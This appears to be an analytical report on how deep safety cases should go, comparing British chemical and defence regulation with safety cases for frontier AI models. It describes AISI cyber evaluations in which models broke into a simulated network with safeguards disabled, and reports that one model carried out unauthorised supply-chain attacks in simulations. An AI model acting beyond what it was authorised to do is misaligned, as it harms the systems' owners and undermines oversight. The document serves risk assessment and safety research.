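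*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small sets of test queries to deployments up to 1,000 times larger, which would save a great deal of testing. The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which is much more plausible for accidental failures than for deliberate attacks.

Trials of AI models are often not independent either. Suppose a developer writes 300 harmful requests and has another model reword each one 10,000 times. If the rewordings of a request nearly always succeed or fail together, the developer learns little more from the 3 million prompts than it would from 300 trials. Its results would then support a failure rate of about one in 100 instead of one in a million. Real users also share discoveries, so one successful trick can cause thousands of failures in a day.

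The cost formula is also hard to apply because nobody knows p0 or L. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. The risk from a single release is a narrower question, but the developer has no record of similar disasters from which to calculate it.

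When the stakes are clearly high, even large errors in p0 and L change the best effort relatively little. Overestimating either tenfold adds only 4.6 person-months. Errors in k, the productivity of the work, can matter more. Halving k in the $10 billion example raises the best effort from 13.8 person-months to 24.9. But a developer still needs the rough early estimate of risk that premise 3 assumes, because if p0 were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the formula would recommend no assurance against the same $10 billion loss.

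## Whether effort should follow the worst case, the remaining risk or the uncertainty

The cost formula requires a figure for risk, but people who want effort to be proportionate to risk mean different things by it. Some mean the worst case, which is roughly the unmitigated risk, and others mean the remaining risk. A third group wants effort to follow uncertainty, meaning how little anyone knows about the risk. These measures can rank the same systems differently, as the three invented systems below show. The figures are expected deaths per year.

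| System | Unmitigated risk | Remaining risk (best estimate) | Plausible range for remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful chatbot with heavily tested safeguards | 10 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 |
| A hospital triage assistant whose advice nurses check | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| A new kind of protein-design model | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 to 4 |

A regulator with time to review only one of the three systems would choose the chatbot if effort followed the worst case, the triage assistant if it followed the remaining risk, and the protein model if it followed the uncertainty.

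Remaining risk is the natural basis for deciding whether to release a system, because it is the risk the public will bear. But it is a poor guide to how much assurance the system needs, because it depends on how well the safeguards work, which the assurance has yet to establish. If the chatbot's safeguards prevented 90% of the harm instead of 99.9%, its remaining risk would go from the lowest in the table to the highest. If developers could get lighter scrutiny by claiming strong safeguards, they would have a reason to exaggerate them, and the lighter scrutiny would make the exaggeration harder to catch.

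Using unmitigated risk avoids this problem, but assessors must imagine a system that may never exist, and safeguards are sometimes hard to separate from the system itself. For example, a developer might remove virology papers from a model's training data. If the removal counts as a safeguard, the unmitigated risk is that of a model trained on those papers. If it counts as part of the design, the developer can make an inability argument and may need to do much less assurance work for the same model.

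The best argument for matching effort to uncertainty is that assurance produces knowledge, which is worth most where people have least of it. Suppose two models would each bring $5 million in benefits and $500,000 in expected losses. Engineers know the first model's risk precisely. The second is probably harmless but has a 1% chance of being a dangerous type that would cause $50 million in expected losses, and a $100,000 test would reveal which type it is. Testing the first model would waste money, since the developer would release it whatever the result. Testing the second gains $350,000 on average, after paying for the test, because the developer can withhold the model if it proves dangerous.

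Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to how much effort a model needs, though. An unfamiliar model that writes limericks doesn't need months of assurance work if even the highest plausible estimate of its harm is negligible. The risk estimate should also include some of the effect of uncertainty. If the protein model has a 10% chance of causing four deaths a year, its expected deaths are at least 0.4 a year, well above the triage assistant's, even though the best single guess is 0.02.

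### The choice in Defence Standard 00-56

British military suppliers have worked under more than one of these criteria. Defence Standard 00-56 contains the Ministry of Defence's safety requirements for its contractors, whose products can range from pumps to ships. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes the standard's 2007 issue as goal-based. One part of the standard sets out requirements, and the other gives guidance on meeting them.

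Issue 3 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, dated 17 December 2004, matched effort to the worst case and to complexity. Part 1 required effort and detail to be "commensurate with the potential risk posed by the system", meaning its risk without mitigation, and with its complexity. The Ministry explained in the guidance that simple systems may have few safety requirements because they do little, so their safety cases can be simpler.

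In the guidance for Issue 4, dated 1 June 2007, the Ministry of Defence kept this passage and added that the scale and depth of a safety case should be "proportionate to uncertainty, not just to safety risk". Issue 4 therefore contains both wordings. The new passage sorted systems by whether people were familiar with the problem and with the solution:

| | Familiar solution | Unfamiliar solution |
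|---|---|---|
| **Familiar problem** | No great depth of analysis, as with a ship's stability certificate | A justification of why the new solution is acceptable in its setting, as when a contractor automates a manual task |
| **Unfamiliar problem** | An argument focused on the problem, as with commercial equipment from another field | Much more detailed analysis and argument, with deeper evidence |

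The two passages can conflict, as they do for the ship's certificate. An unstable ship could drown its whole crew, so its unmitigated risk is high and, under the older passage, it needs a lot of work. Under the newer passage it needs little, because naval architects understand stability well. The ministry made acceptance of the safety case the final test of whether a contractor had done enough, and advised contractors to keep talking to the responsible officials throughout the project. This is sensible, but it leaves contractors to find out how much work is enough by negotiating.

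Later revisions moved away from both wordings. The Ministry of Defence (2014) rewrote the scope statement of Part 1, and by 2017 the scope statement of Part 2 was about "tailoring", or adjusting the standard's clauses to suit each contract (Ministry of Defence, 2017). The revision of 14 October 2023 appears to be the latest, and its scope statements include neither passage. The new guidance, Issue 6 of Part 2, makes the "range and depth" of safety work depend on a project's scope, size, complexity, lifecycle phase and contractual arrangements. This list keeps complexity from 2004 but does not include risk.

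All three measures still appear in the 2023 requirements (Issue 8 of Part 1), though for separate purposes. The Ministry of Defence lets contractors use a justified estimate of the reasonable worst case when they cannot quantify a risk. They must then work out the risk that remains after safeguards, and they may refine their estimates as uncertainty falls. One note recommends resources "commensurate with the risk", without specifying which risk, and another says that new and fast-moving technologies may need closer monitoring and more frequent analysis. The ministry's policy for all of British defence, *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases*, is looser still, requiring risk assessments to be proportionate to the activity.

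### The circularity objection

The circularity in premise 3, that somebody must assess the risk to know how deeply to assess it, affects every yardstick. The problem is worst for remaining risk, because estimating that means testing the safeguards, which often takes more effort than any other part of the work. Estimating unmitigated risk requires tests of what the model can do. Unfamiliarity is easier to judge, since people often know when they have not seen something before, although they can be wrong about this too.

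The usual reply is to start with a low-effort screen. Under the Ministry of Defence's internal procedures, staff first set a risk category and then consult guidance on how rigorous to be. If the screen is inconclusive, a cautious assessor does more work, as OpenAI did before releasing its Astra model. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Preliminary tests of Astra could not rule this out, so OpenAI scaled up its testing of safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

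The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. In the earlier screening example, 86 of the 100 models pass the 20-hour test, and one of those is dangerous. Suppose a full assessment costs $100,000 per model and would certainly find the danger. Fully assessing the 86 models that passed would then cost $8.6 million, which is worthwhile if the expected loss from releasing the dangerous one is higher than that.

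A stricter pass mark might miss only 1% of dangerous models but flag 40 harmless ones. About one in 1,100 of the models that pass would then be dangerous, which raises the break-even loss to about $110 million. The total work would rise from 16,000 hours to about 47,000, still less than half the work of fully assessing every model.

Whoever sets the pass mark therefore needs a rough idea of how bad a disaster could be. This brings back some of the circularity, but in a milder form, because listing what a model might conceivably do takes days, while measuring how likely it is to do those things can take months.

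Assessors can also decide how much to test during the evaluation, rather than in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop, which AISI says keeps an evaluation running where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. But this helps only with questions that someone has thought to ask. For example, assessors could estimate precisely how often a model gives bad medical advice and still not know whether it could break into a power company.

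### Buncefield and the worst credible accident

Assessors can choose the wrong worst case, as they did for British petrol depots. Before December 2005, safety and planning decisions rested on the assumption that escaped fuel would form a pool and burn inside the bunds (the walls around the tanks) while firefighters brought it under control. The official inquiry, by the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, found that planners had not considered a huge vapour cloud from a storage tank credible enough to plan for. At the Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, the operators and regulators had considered a vapour cloud where road tankers loaded, but they judged it less dangerous to people off the site than a large pool fire.

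On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into the depot's Tank 912 at about 550 cubic metres an hour. At around 3 a.m. the tank's gauge stopped moving, although the tank was still filling. By about 5.20 it was full, and the system that should have cut off the supply apparently did not operate. Petrol ran over the side, broke into droplets and mixed with the air to form a cloud, which exploded at 6.01. At the pumping rates the Board reports, roughly 400 cubic metres would have spilled by then.

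The fire engulfed more than 20 large tanks and, according to CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*, burned for several days. Forty-three people were injured, but nobody died. The Board's best estimate of the blast pressure in nearby car parks was 700 to 1,000 millibars, whereas a method then in use would have predicted 20 to 50. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, accepted in *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1* that no earlier hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion.

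This counts against worst-case grading, but less than it may seem to. The three sites at Buncefield were already in the "top tier" of British major-hazard sites, so imagining a worse accident would not have moved them to a higher category, but it might have changed where the effort went. Bunds hold liquid but do little to stop a large cloud of vapour, and the Board concluded that the most urgent task was to keep fuel from escaping.

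Grading by familiarity might have done worse. Storing petrol in large tanks was an old solution to an old problem, so the 2007 guidance would probably have put it in the box that needs the least analysis. People were also less familiar with the danger than they believed. In the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, the Board's chairman recalled that the Board first accepted the common view among British experts that the explosion was unprecedented, but soon learned that other large petrol vapour clouds had caused incidents elsewhere.

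A search of foreign accident records would have been a very small burden compared with the harm the explosion caused. A screen for AI models could include a similar search for incidents involving related systems. It could also require developers to list the disasters they have dismissed as not credible, with their reasons, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

### Weak models, narrow models and models nobody can recall

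A model with modest abilities can be dangerous if people give it an important job. Suppose a hospital uses a small language model to turn doctors' notes into drug doses. A regulator that looked only at the model's abilities would ask for almost no assurance, because the model could never help anyone build a weapon, but a misplaced decimal point could kill a patient. The remaining risk looks small if a pharmacist checks each dose, but it depends on how carefully the pharmacist still checks after seeing 500 correct ones.

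The worst-case yardstick works well for this example if assessors apply it to the model in its setting. The Ministry of Defence's 2023 guidance makes a similar point about a commercial winch. The supplier can explain how the winch might stick or trap someone's hands, and how much it can lift, but the risk to life depends on whether a ship uses it to take on supplies or to lower a lifeboat. The lifeboat system needs a safety case, and a summary of the winch's properties may be enough to support that case. By the same reasoning, the hospital and its software supplier would do most of the assurance for the dosing system, and the model's developer would have to give them an honest account of the model's error rates and limits.

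A narrow tool for designing proteins is harder to grade. It cannot hold a conversation and may have used too little training compute to attract a regulator's attention, but in the worst case it could contribute to a pandemic. If effort followed the worst case alone, even a tool used to improve washing powder would need heavy assurance. Uncertainty is a useful second measure here. A developer whose tool closely matches several well-studied ones could submit a comparison with them, while a tool that designs proteins of a kind nobody has tested would need deeper work.

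Remaining risk is a less reliable guide for these tools, because the main safeguard may be limiting access to vetted scientists. In October 2026, AISI described tests of whether coding agents could recreate published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this, restricting access to the original tool reduces the risk less than its developer might claim.

The yardsticks give similar answers for an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. Users can remove many of its safeguards, so over time the remaining risk approaches the unmitigated risk. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not survive further training by someone else. It also found that models perform better when evaluators give them more computing power, so later users with bigger budgets may get more out of the same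 model than its developer did.

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Suppose a flaw creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each month. If a company runs the model on its own servers and fixes the flaw after two months, the total chance is about 1 in 5,000. If people use downloaded copies for five years, it is about 1 in 170. An open release therefore justifies more assurance than a hosted release of the same model, even though their unmitigated risk in any one month is the same.

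Not every small open model needs a long safety case. AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match closed models' more recent jumps. A small general-purpose model far behind the leading open models gives attackers little they could not already download, and a short comparison could show this. The comparison would not work for a small model that specialises in biology, because a larger general model might be worse at the task that matters.

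### A new model that resembles its predecessor

For a new version of a model, the safety case that takes the least effort is an argument that little has changed. If the last version could not do serious harm, its safeguards worked and millions of people used it without a disaster, a short update seems justified whether effort follows the worst case, the remaining risk or the uncertainty.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how badly this can fail. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models had to break into without human help. Its builders reviewed the design's security and did not deliberately plant a way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which for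 GPT-6.2 Astra meant all 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test is evidence about unmitigated risk, not about what members of the public could do with the models. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. Even so, the result surprised the people who built the test, who had expected it to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

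Other tests found a large but less dramatic difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that success rose from 17% to 39% on the firm's hard challenges and from 14% to 63% on its easy ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

When a task has many steps, a moderate improvement in a model's reliability at each step can sharply raise its chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and any failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. Real agents can retry, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a developer cannot assume that a modest gain on short exercises will mean a modest gain on a whole attack.

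Extrapolating from past progress would not fully solve the problem. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. New versions can also behave differently. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's previous models.

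A developer can still reuse some evidence from the previous version. If the old model could break into a network, assuming that the new one can too is cautious and usually reasonable, but if the old model could not, the developer should test again. Repeating a test also takes much less time than designing it, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about five hours to solve Zero Energy. But a test that a model passes every time can't show how much more dangerous its successor is, so someone will eventually have to build a harder one.

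## How British chemical and defence regulators set the depth of a safety case

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates Britain's chemical sites, and the Ministry of Defence, which oversees the safety of its own equipment, both have written procedures for deciding how deep a safety case should go. HSE looks mainly at the worst case and the remaining risk, while the ministry looks at the worst case and at how complex or novel the system is.

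### How HSE grades a chemical site

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) apply to more than 700 British businesses, according to CATCH (2025), an industry group. Operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, and those in the upper of two tiers must also send the regulators a safety report, which works much like a safety case.

HSE tells its assessors to form a view on proportionality before they judge a report. Under HSE's *HID - Safety Report Assessment Guide*, which covers highly flammable liquids, the assessor starts with the worst accident the site could have and the number of people it might kill or seriously injure. The assessor then considers who is nearby, including workers and any schools or hospitals, and how much risk remains after the operator's safeguards. The argument needs to be deeper where more people are at risk, such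 as when a petrol tank is beside a housing estate rather than in an empty valley.

The operator supplies most of these facts, so it has some influence over its own grade. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* lets operators put accidents into casualty bands, such as 20 to 100 or 100 to 500 people at risk of death, but warns that an operator expecting 50 to 150 deaths might choose the lower band. Many operators were reluctant to give casualty figures because the figures go on a public register.

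The assessor's view determines what kind of analysis to expect:

- **Qualitative.** The operator describes the hazards and compares its precautions with recognised codes. It may not need to estimate any probabilities.
- **Semi-quantitative.** The operator sorts possible accidents into broad categories of likelihood and severity.
- **Quantitative.** The operator calculates how often people would come to a given level of harm and compares the results with numerical limits.

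Even at the highest level, HSE does not always expect a full numerical model of the site, but the work can still be considerable. HSE's *Charging for COMAH Activities* describes an oil refinery with about 350 employees, whose safety report had a core volume and nine further reports on individual installations. The time spent assessing them was 996 for HSE and 90 for the environmental regulator, presumably in hours. These figures exclude the refinery's own work in writing the reports.

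The numerical limits come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* and divide risk into three bands. For a member of the public, HSE treats a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable and a chance below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A site near the top of this middle band must provide more evidence than one near the bottom, and inspectors spend more time on it.

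Under a separate HSE criterion, the chance that a single industrial activity causes an accident killing 50 or more people should be less than 1 in 5,000 a year. When several sites endanger the same person, HSE adds up their risks and applies the 1 in 10,000 limit to the total.

Even when a site meets the risk limits, HSE must still judge whether it has done enough, as it did at Canvey Island. HSE's first study of the combined risk from several sites there, in 1978, found the risk unacceptable. A second study, in 1981, used better methods and accounted for planned improvements, and put the risk about 20 times lower. The highest individual risk was then about 1 in 29,000 a year, which HSE later described as close to the limit of tolerability. Even so, HSE decided that the sites did not have to do more. When critics called this too lenient, HSE replied that it judged each case on its facts and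 that nobody should automatically apply its conclusions elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to regulate unusual sites, but it makes past decisions less useful to a company trying to predict what will satisfy HSE.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

An operator showing that a risk is ALARP starts with good practice, meaning the precautions HSE recognises as satisfying the law. If the risk is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice is usually enough. In the middle band, the operator must also answer two questions from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

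On the second question, the operator may have to adopt a measure even if it costs more than it is worth. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a company may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. A company also can't refuse a measure because it can't afford it, since HSE does not consider its size or finances, as a Ministry of Defence presentation (2019) notes.

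The proportion factor is the cost of a measure divided by the value of the harm it would prevent. HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate. In its circulars to inspectors, it suggested a threshold of about 1 for risks that are nearly acceptable, rising to about 10 for risks that are nearly intolerable. One circular gives 10 as a suggested upper value, but another, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, gives it as the minimum HSE would expect at the intolerable boundary.

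UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the association of British onshore pipeline operators, works through several examples with fictional figures. In one, an operator could lay 100 metres of protective slabs over a suburban pipeline for £125,000, or £3,125 a year over 40 years. The slabs would cut the expected number of casualties from 0.000441 a year to 0.0000768, a reduction of about 0.000364. The cost is therefore about £8.6 million for each casualty prevented, which is 3.4 times the £2.5 million at which UKOPA values preventing a death.

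An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the slabs, because they cost more than three times what they are worth. Under ALARP the operator cannot refuse them on these grounds, since UKOPA recommends a limit of 10. The guide's rural examples come out differently:

| Measure | Total cost | Casualties prevented per year | Cost per casualty prevented | Proportion factor | UKOPA's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
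| Slabs over a suburban pipeline | £125,000 | 0.000364 | £8.6 million | 3.4 | Not grossly disproportionate |
| Slabs over a rural pipeline | £375,000 | 0.000370 | £25.4 million | 10.1 | Borderline |
| Thicker pipe in the same rural area | £1,000,000 | 0.000401 | £62.3 million | 24.9 | Grossly disproportionate |

The gross disproportion test determines which safeguards a company must buy. It also affects assurance effort, because a company that refuses a safeguard has to prove that it may. The proof takes more work when the result is close to the test's threshold. For the rural slabs, UKOPA advises the operator to check that all its assumptions are adequate and cautious.

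The case for refusing the thicker pipe may be weaker than it looks. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the true benefit of the thicker pipe were three times the estimate, the proportion factor would be about 8, and the operator could no longer refuse it. The refusal is secure only if the operator has already used cautious figures.

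The estimates matter even more for rare disasters. The checklist describes a plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 240, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. Over the plant's 25-year life, the expected harm is valued at £8,200. Multiplying that by a factor of 10, the company might have to spend about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. If the chance were really 1 in 10,000, it might have to spend £820,000. HSE accepted that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It therefore expected operators to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face when the uncertainty is large or the worst case could kill many people.

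### Which guidance is in force

HSE has withdrawn SPC/Permissioning/37, the circular that contains the two questions, and SPC/Permissioning/39, its companion on ALARP decisions. HSE's *Semi permanent circulars* lists both as now in the National Archives. HSE generally moves circulars there once they are more than six years old, so the withdrawal doesn't show that HSE rejected their contents.

Much of the method remains in other documents. The 2015 regulations still apply, and the Environment Agency's *Control of major accident hazards (COMAH) offences* treats a failure to take all measures necessary as a breach of them. HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* includes a 2015 manual for assessing safety reports and the guide to flammable liquids, which dates from the earlier 1999 regulations. HSE's circular on casualty figures and its general page on cost-benefit analysis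 are still listed without withdrawal notices. On the cost-benefit page, HSE gives rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Neilson and Nicholls explain in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* that trade associations asked HSE to clarify its expectations in 2020, more than 20 years after the 1999 regulations. A lack of guidance in some areas had led companies to misread those expectations. Some operators, for example, suggested dividing a person's risk by the number of shifts, because any one worker was on site only part of the time. With three shifts, this would turn a worker's risk of 1 in 500 a year, which is above HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000, into an apparently tolerable 1 in 1,500.

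HSE and industry began writing a joint guideline in 2021. It was out for review in November 2025, according to CATCH, and they planned to publish it in the first half of 2026. The guideline should help, but the delay suggests that a goal-based regime can leave companies unsure for years how much proof they must provide, even in an industry with many experts.

### The Ministry of Defence's sorting questions

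The Ministry of Defence sorts its equipment by risk with a short series of questions. Staff first ask what kind of system they have and what stage of its life it is in. An off-the-shelf product in service can go into a medium-low category, or low if it is simple, but only if enough evidence of its safety already exists. The ministry does not count being off the shelf as evidence in itself.

Staff then ask about the worst credible accident and the system's complexity:

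| Worst credible accident | Simpler system | Complex or novel system |
|---|---|---|
| Several deaths | High | High |
| One death or several severe injuries | Medium | High |
| One minor injury | Low | Low to medium |

The category affects five aspects of the work:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process** | Rigorous quantitative assessment | Possibly qualitative, but quantitative for new systems | Qualitative assessment |
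| **Effort** | Significant | Medium, and more for new systems | Medium |
| **Competence** | An expert leads, and the others are at least practitioners | At least practitioners | At least supervised practitioners |
| **Output** | A safety case with an argument and quantitative evidence | A safety case, with an argument for all but simple, low-risk systems | Possibly just a safety statement |
| **Independent review** | Required | Considered, and applied to novel or complex projects | Not required |

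The ministry's procedure is inconsistent about how much effort each risk level needs. Its summary assigns "medium" effort to both low-risk and medium-risk systems, so any saving on low-risk systems would come mostly from who does the work and who checks it. Elsewhere in the procedure, the ministry accepts that the simplest low-risk products may need only a certificate of conformance. The summary also makes independent review of medium-risk projects depend on whether they are novel or complex, but the detailed text says that an independent auditor should review all of them. This could leave both ministry staff and small suppliers unsure whether a project needs an auditor.

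Even a low-risk project has to follow the ministry's whole safety management system and keep its risks to life ALARP; only the time and resources vary. This resembles the goal-based ideal, but it also means every project has some paperwork.

The ministry warns that its categories can mislead because they don't account for how many people are exposed to a hazard or how often harm occurs. Suppose soldiers use a tool a million times a year, and one use in 1,000 causes a minor cut. The ministry's questions classify the tool as low-risk, but it causes 1,000 injuries a year. At the £11,000 per slight injury in UKOPA's 2004 checklist, that harm comes to £11 million a year. A simple machine with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of killing two people is classified as high-risk, though at the checklist's £1.25 million per death its expected harm comes to 25 pence a year.

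It is reasonable to worry more about deaths than cuts, but not to ignore a ratio that large. The ministry recommends using the questions only to form a preliminary view of where to put resources, and having a safety committee endorse the result.

### The Nimrod safety case

The RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 had been assessed as safe in its safety case before it caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

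*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, explains how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. They left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, "including the fatal one". Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped to write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

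More effort of the same kind would probably not have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours to examine 100 hazards, five of which could destroy the aircraft. If the team divides its time equally, each hazard gets 10 hours. If it reserves half its time for those five, they get 100 hours each and the other 95 get about five.

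Sorting by risk level would not have solved this problem either. A military aircraft whose failure can kill its whole crew belongs in the high category, so the team would know to make a significant effort but not which pipes to look at. Effort has to be proportionate within a safety case as well as between safety cases. HSE's guide applies this principle to some extent, because assessors are supposed to concentrate on the points where the operator most needs a convincing argument.

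Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were invaluable if used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming that the system is safe. He also recommended making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, and wanted the people who fly and maintain equipment to have a major role in writing them.

Some of this advice may be hard to combine, because a short case is easier to read but can leave out the detail a reviewer needs to find a mistake. Haddon-Cave quoted a sensible compromise from Lord Cullen, who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Cullen suggested that the safety case could describe the methods used and include references to the details.

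### What carries over to AI

HSE's order of work would suit AI fairly well. A reviewer could consider the worst harm a model might cause, who would be exposed to it and how much safety depends on the safeguards before deciding whether to expect one page or months of trials. HSE's two questions can also be answered without numbers. For example, a company that offers a dangerous model to anonymous users would have to explain why it does not check their identities.

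Adding up risks from several sites would be useful for AI regulation too. If 20 companies each release a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, the total chance of a disaster is about 1 in 5,000 per year. A regulator that reviewed each model separately might accept all 20 without noticing the total.

HSE's calculations are much harder to apply to AI, because they need accident data. Chemical engineers have failure rates for many kinds of equipment, but their estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten. No comparable record exists for AI-enabled catastrophes. If the chance of the explosion in UKOPA's checklist could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 a year, the most the company might have to spend would range from £8,200 to £8.2 million. A proportion factor based on such a wide range would be of very little use to a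 regulator.

HSE's limits for large accidents need less data, because someone can choose a limit without knowing whether a system meets it. In its withdrawn circular, HSE assumed that the tolerable frequency of an accident falls in proportion to the number of deaths, and that the broadly acceptable frequency is about 100 times lower than the tolerable limit. On those assumptions, extending the 50-death criterion to accidents with 1,000 or more deaths gives a broadly acceptable frequency of about 1 in 10 million a year, which matches the target in the AI safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues. But HSE's criterion applies to a single industrial activity, and it isn't obvious that one widely used model should get the same allowance as one refinery.

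HSE's approach is also hard to apply when nobody knows in advance who could be harmed. An HSE assessor can find out how many people live near a refinery and estimate how far a toxic cloud would travel. The victims of a pandemic that someone started with a model's help could live anywhere, and most would never have used the model. The approach works better for an AI system in a particular place, such as one that recommends drug doses in a hospital, because the hospital knows roughly how many patients it treats. For general chatbots, the ministry's warning about exposure is more relevant, since a minor harm can affect millions of users.

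The biggest obstacle for AI may be the lack of settled good practice. HSE asks for less assurance from many low-risk sites by letting them follow recognised good practice instead of arguing from scratch. Much of the reduction in effort therefore comes from existing codes and standards, which are closer to prescriptive rules than to goals. HSE establishes good practice by discussing it with employers, unions and others, and warns its staff that a precaution does not become the legal standard just because a few companies have adopted it. By that test, a safeguard that two or three leading AI companies use would not yet count as good practice.

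When a new technology has no good practice yet, HSE expects companies to follow any relevant existing practice and then compare the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. HSE accepts that common sense or professional judgement is often enough for this comparison. The developer of a harmless AI model might therefore need only a short argument, but it would have no recognised code to cite, and a reviewer would have to decide whether the argument was good enough.

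## How the safety case for an AI model grows with its capability and release

AI developers have no settled code of good practice to cite, but they can structure their arguments using templates that researchers have published. Comparing these templates shows what a developer can leave out of a short safety case and what it must add as a model becomes more capable or harder to withdraw.

### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

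The shortest cases usually rest on an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked one out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer builds the argument in four steps:

1. It lists ways the model could contribute to an attack, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
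2. It chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text.
3. It sets a pass mark by estimating how people of different skill levels would do on the same tasks. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
4. It tests the model and shows that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

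This structure keeps the case short for a weak model. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The amount of work in the last step also depends on how sophisticated the attacker is. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker. For a sophisticated one, the developer may have to rewrite prompts, add software tools and train the model further on examples until more work brings little improvement. This supports the premise that a lower-risk model needs less evidence.

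The safety case also needs a margin for later improvement in the model, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises and a non-expert with the model solves 15%. If better prompts and tools raise the model's score by half each year, it will reach about 23% after one year, 34% after two and 51% after three. A company that hosts the model could release it now and prepare a new case within two years, but a company that lets people download it does not have that option, so 15% might be too high. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a case for an open model to need more foresight about risks.

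The result depends heavily on which tasks the developer picks, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model fails. An outside reviewer can check the selection, but deciding when the developer has tested enough is harder. Goemans and colleagues leave open how many ways of testing a model would suffice, and describe this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

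Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for new kinds of attack the template relies on monitoring after release, with plans to revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports its claim about new attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. This gap matters because a monitoring plan may show that the developer would notice a new attack, but someone still has to explain why it would notice in time. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could happen too fast for monitoring to help.

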